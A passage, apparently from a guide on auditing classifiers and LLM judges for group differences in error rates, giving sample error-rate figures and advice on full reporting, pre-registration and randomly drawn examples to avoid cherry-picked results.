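| Error rates, group B | True positive rate 70% ± 28 points; false positive rate 4% ± 1.2 points |
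| Gap (B minus A) | 3.0 points before correction; 0.0 ± 2.2 points after it |

For an LLM judge, the report should also give the full prompt and the rule for turning answers into labels. The auditor should list every model, prompt and threshold tried, including those that showed no gap. Baumann and colleagues could have presented a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real effect, just by choosing among the models and prompts they had tested. They recommend registering these choices publicly before the analysis.

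Finally, the report should print some of the stories with their scores and human labels. The auditor should draw them at random from each group's correct flags, false alarms, misses and correctly unflagged stories, since hand-picked examples can make any classifier look good or bad.
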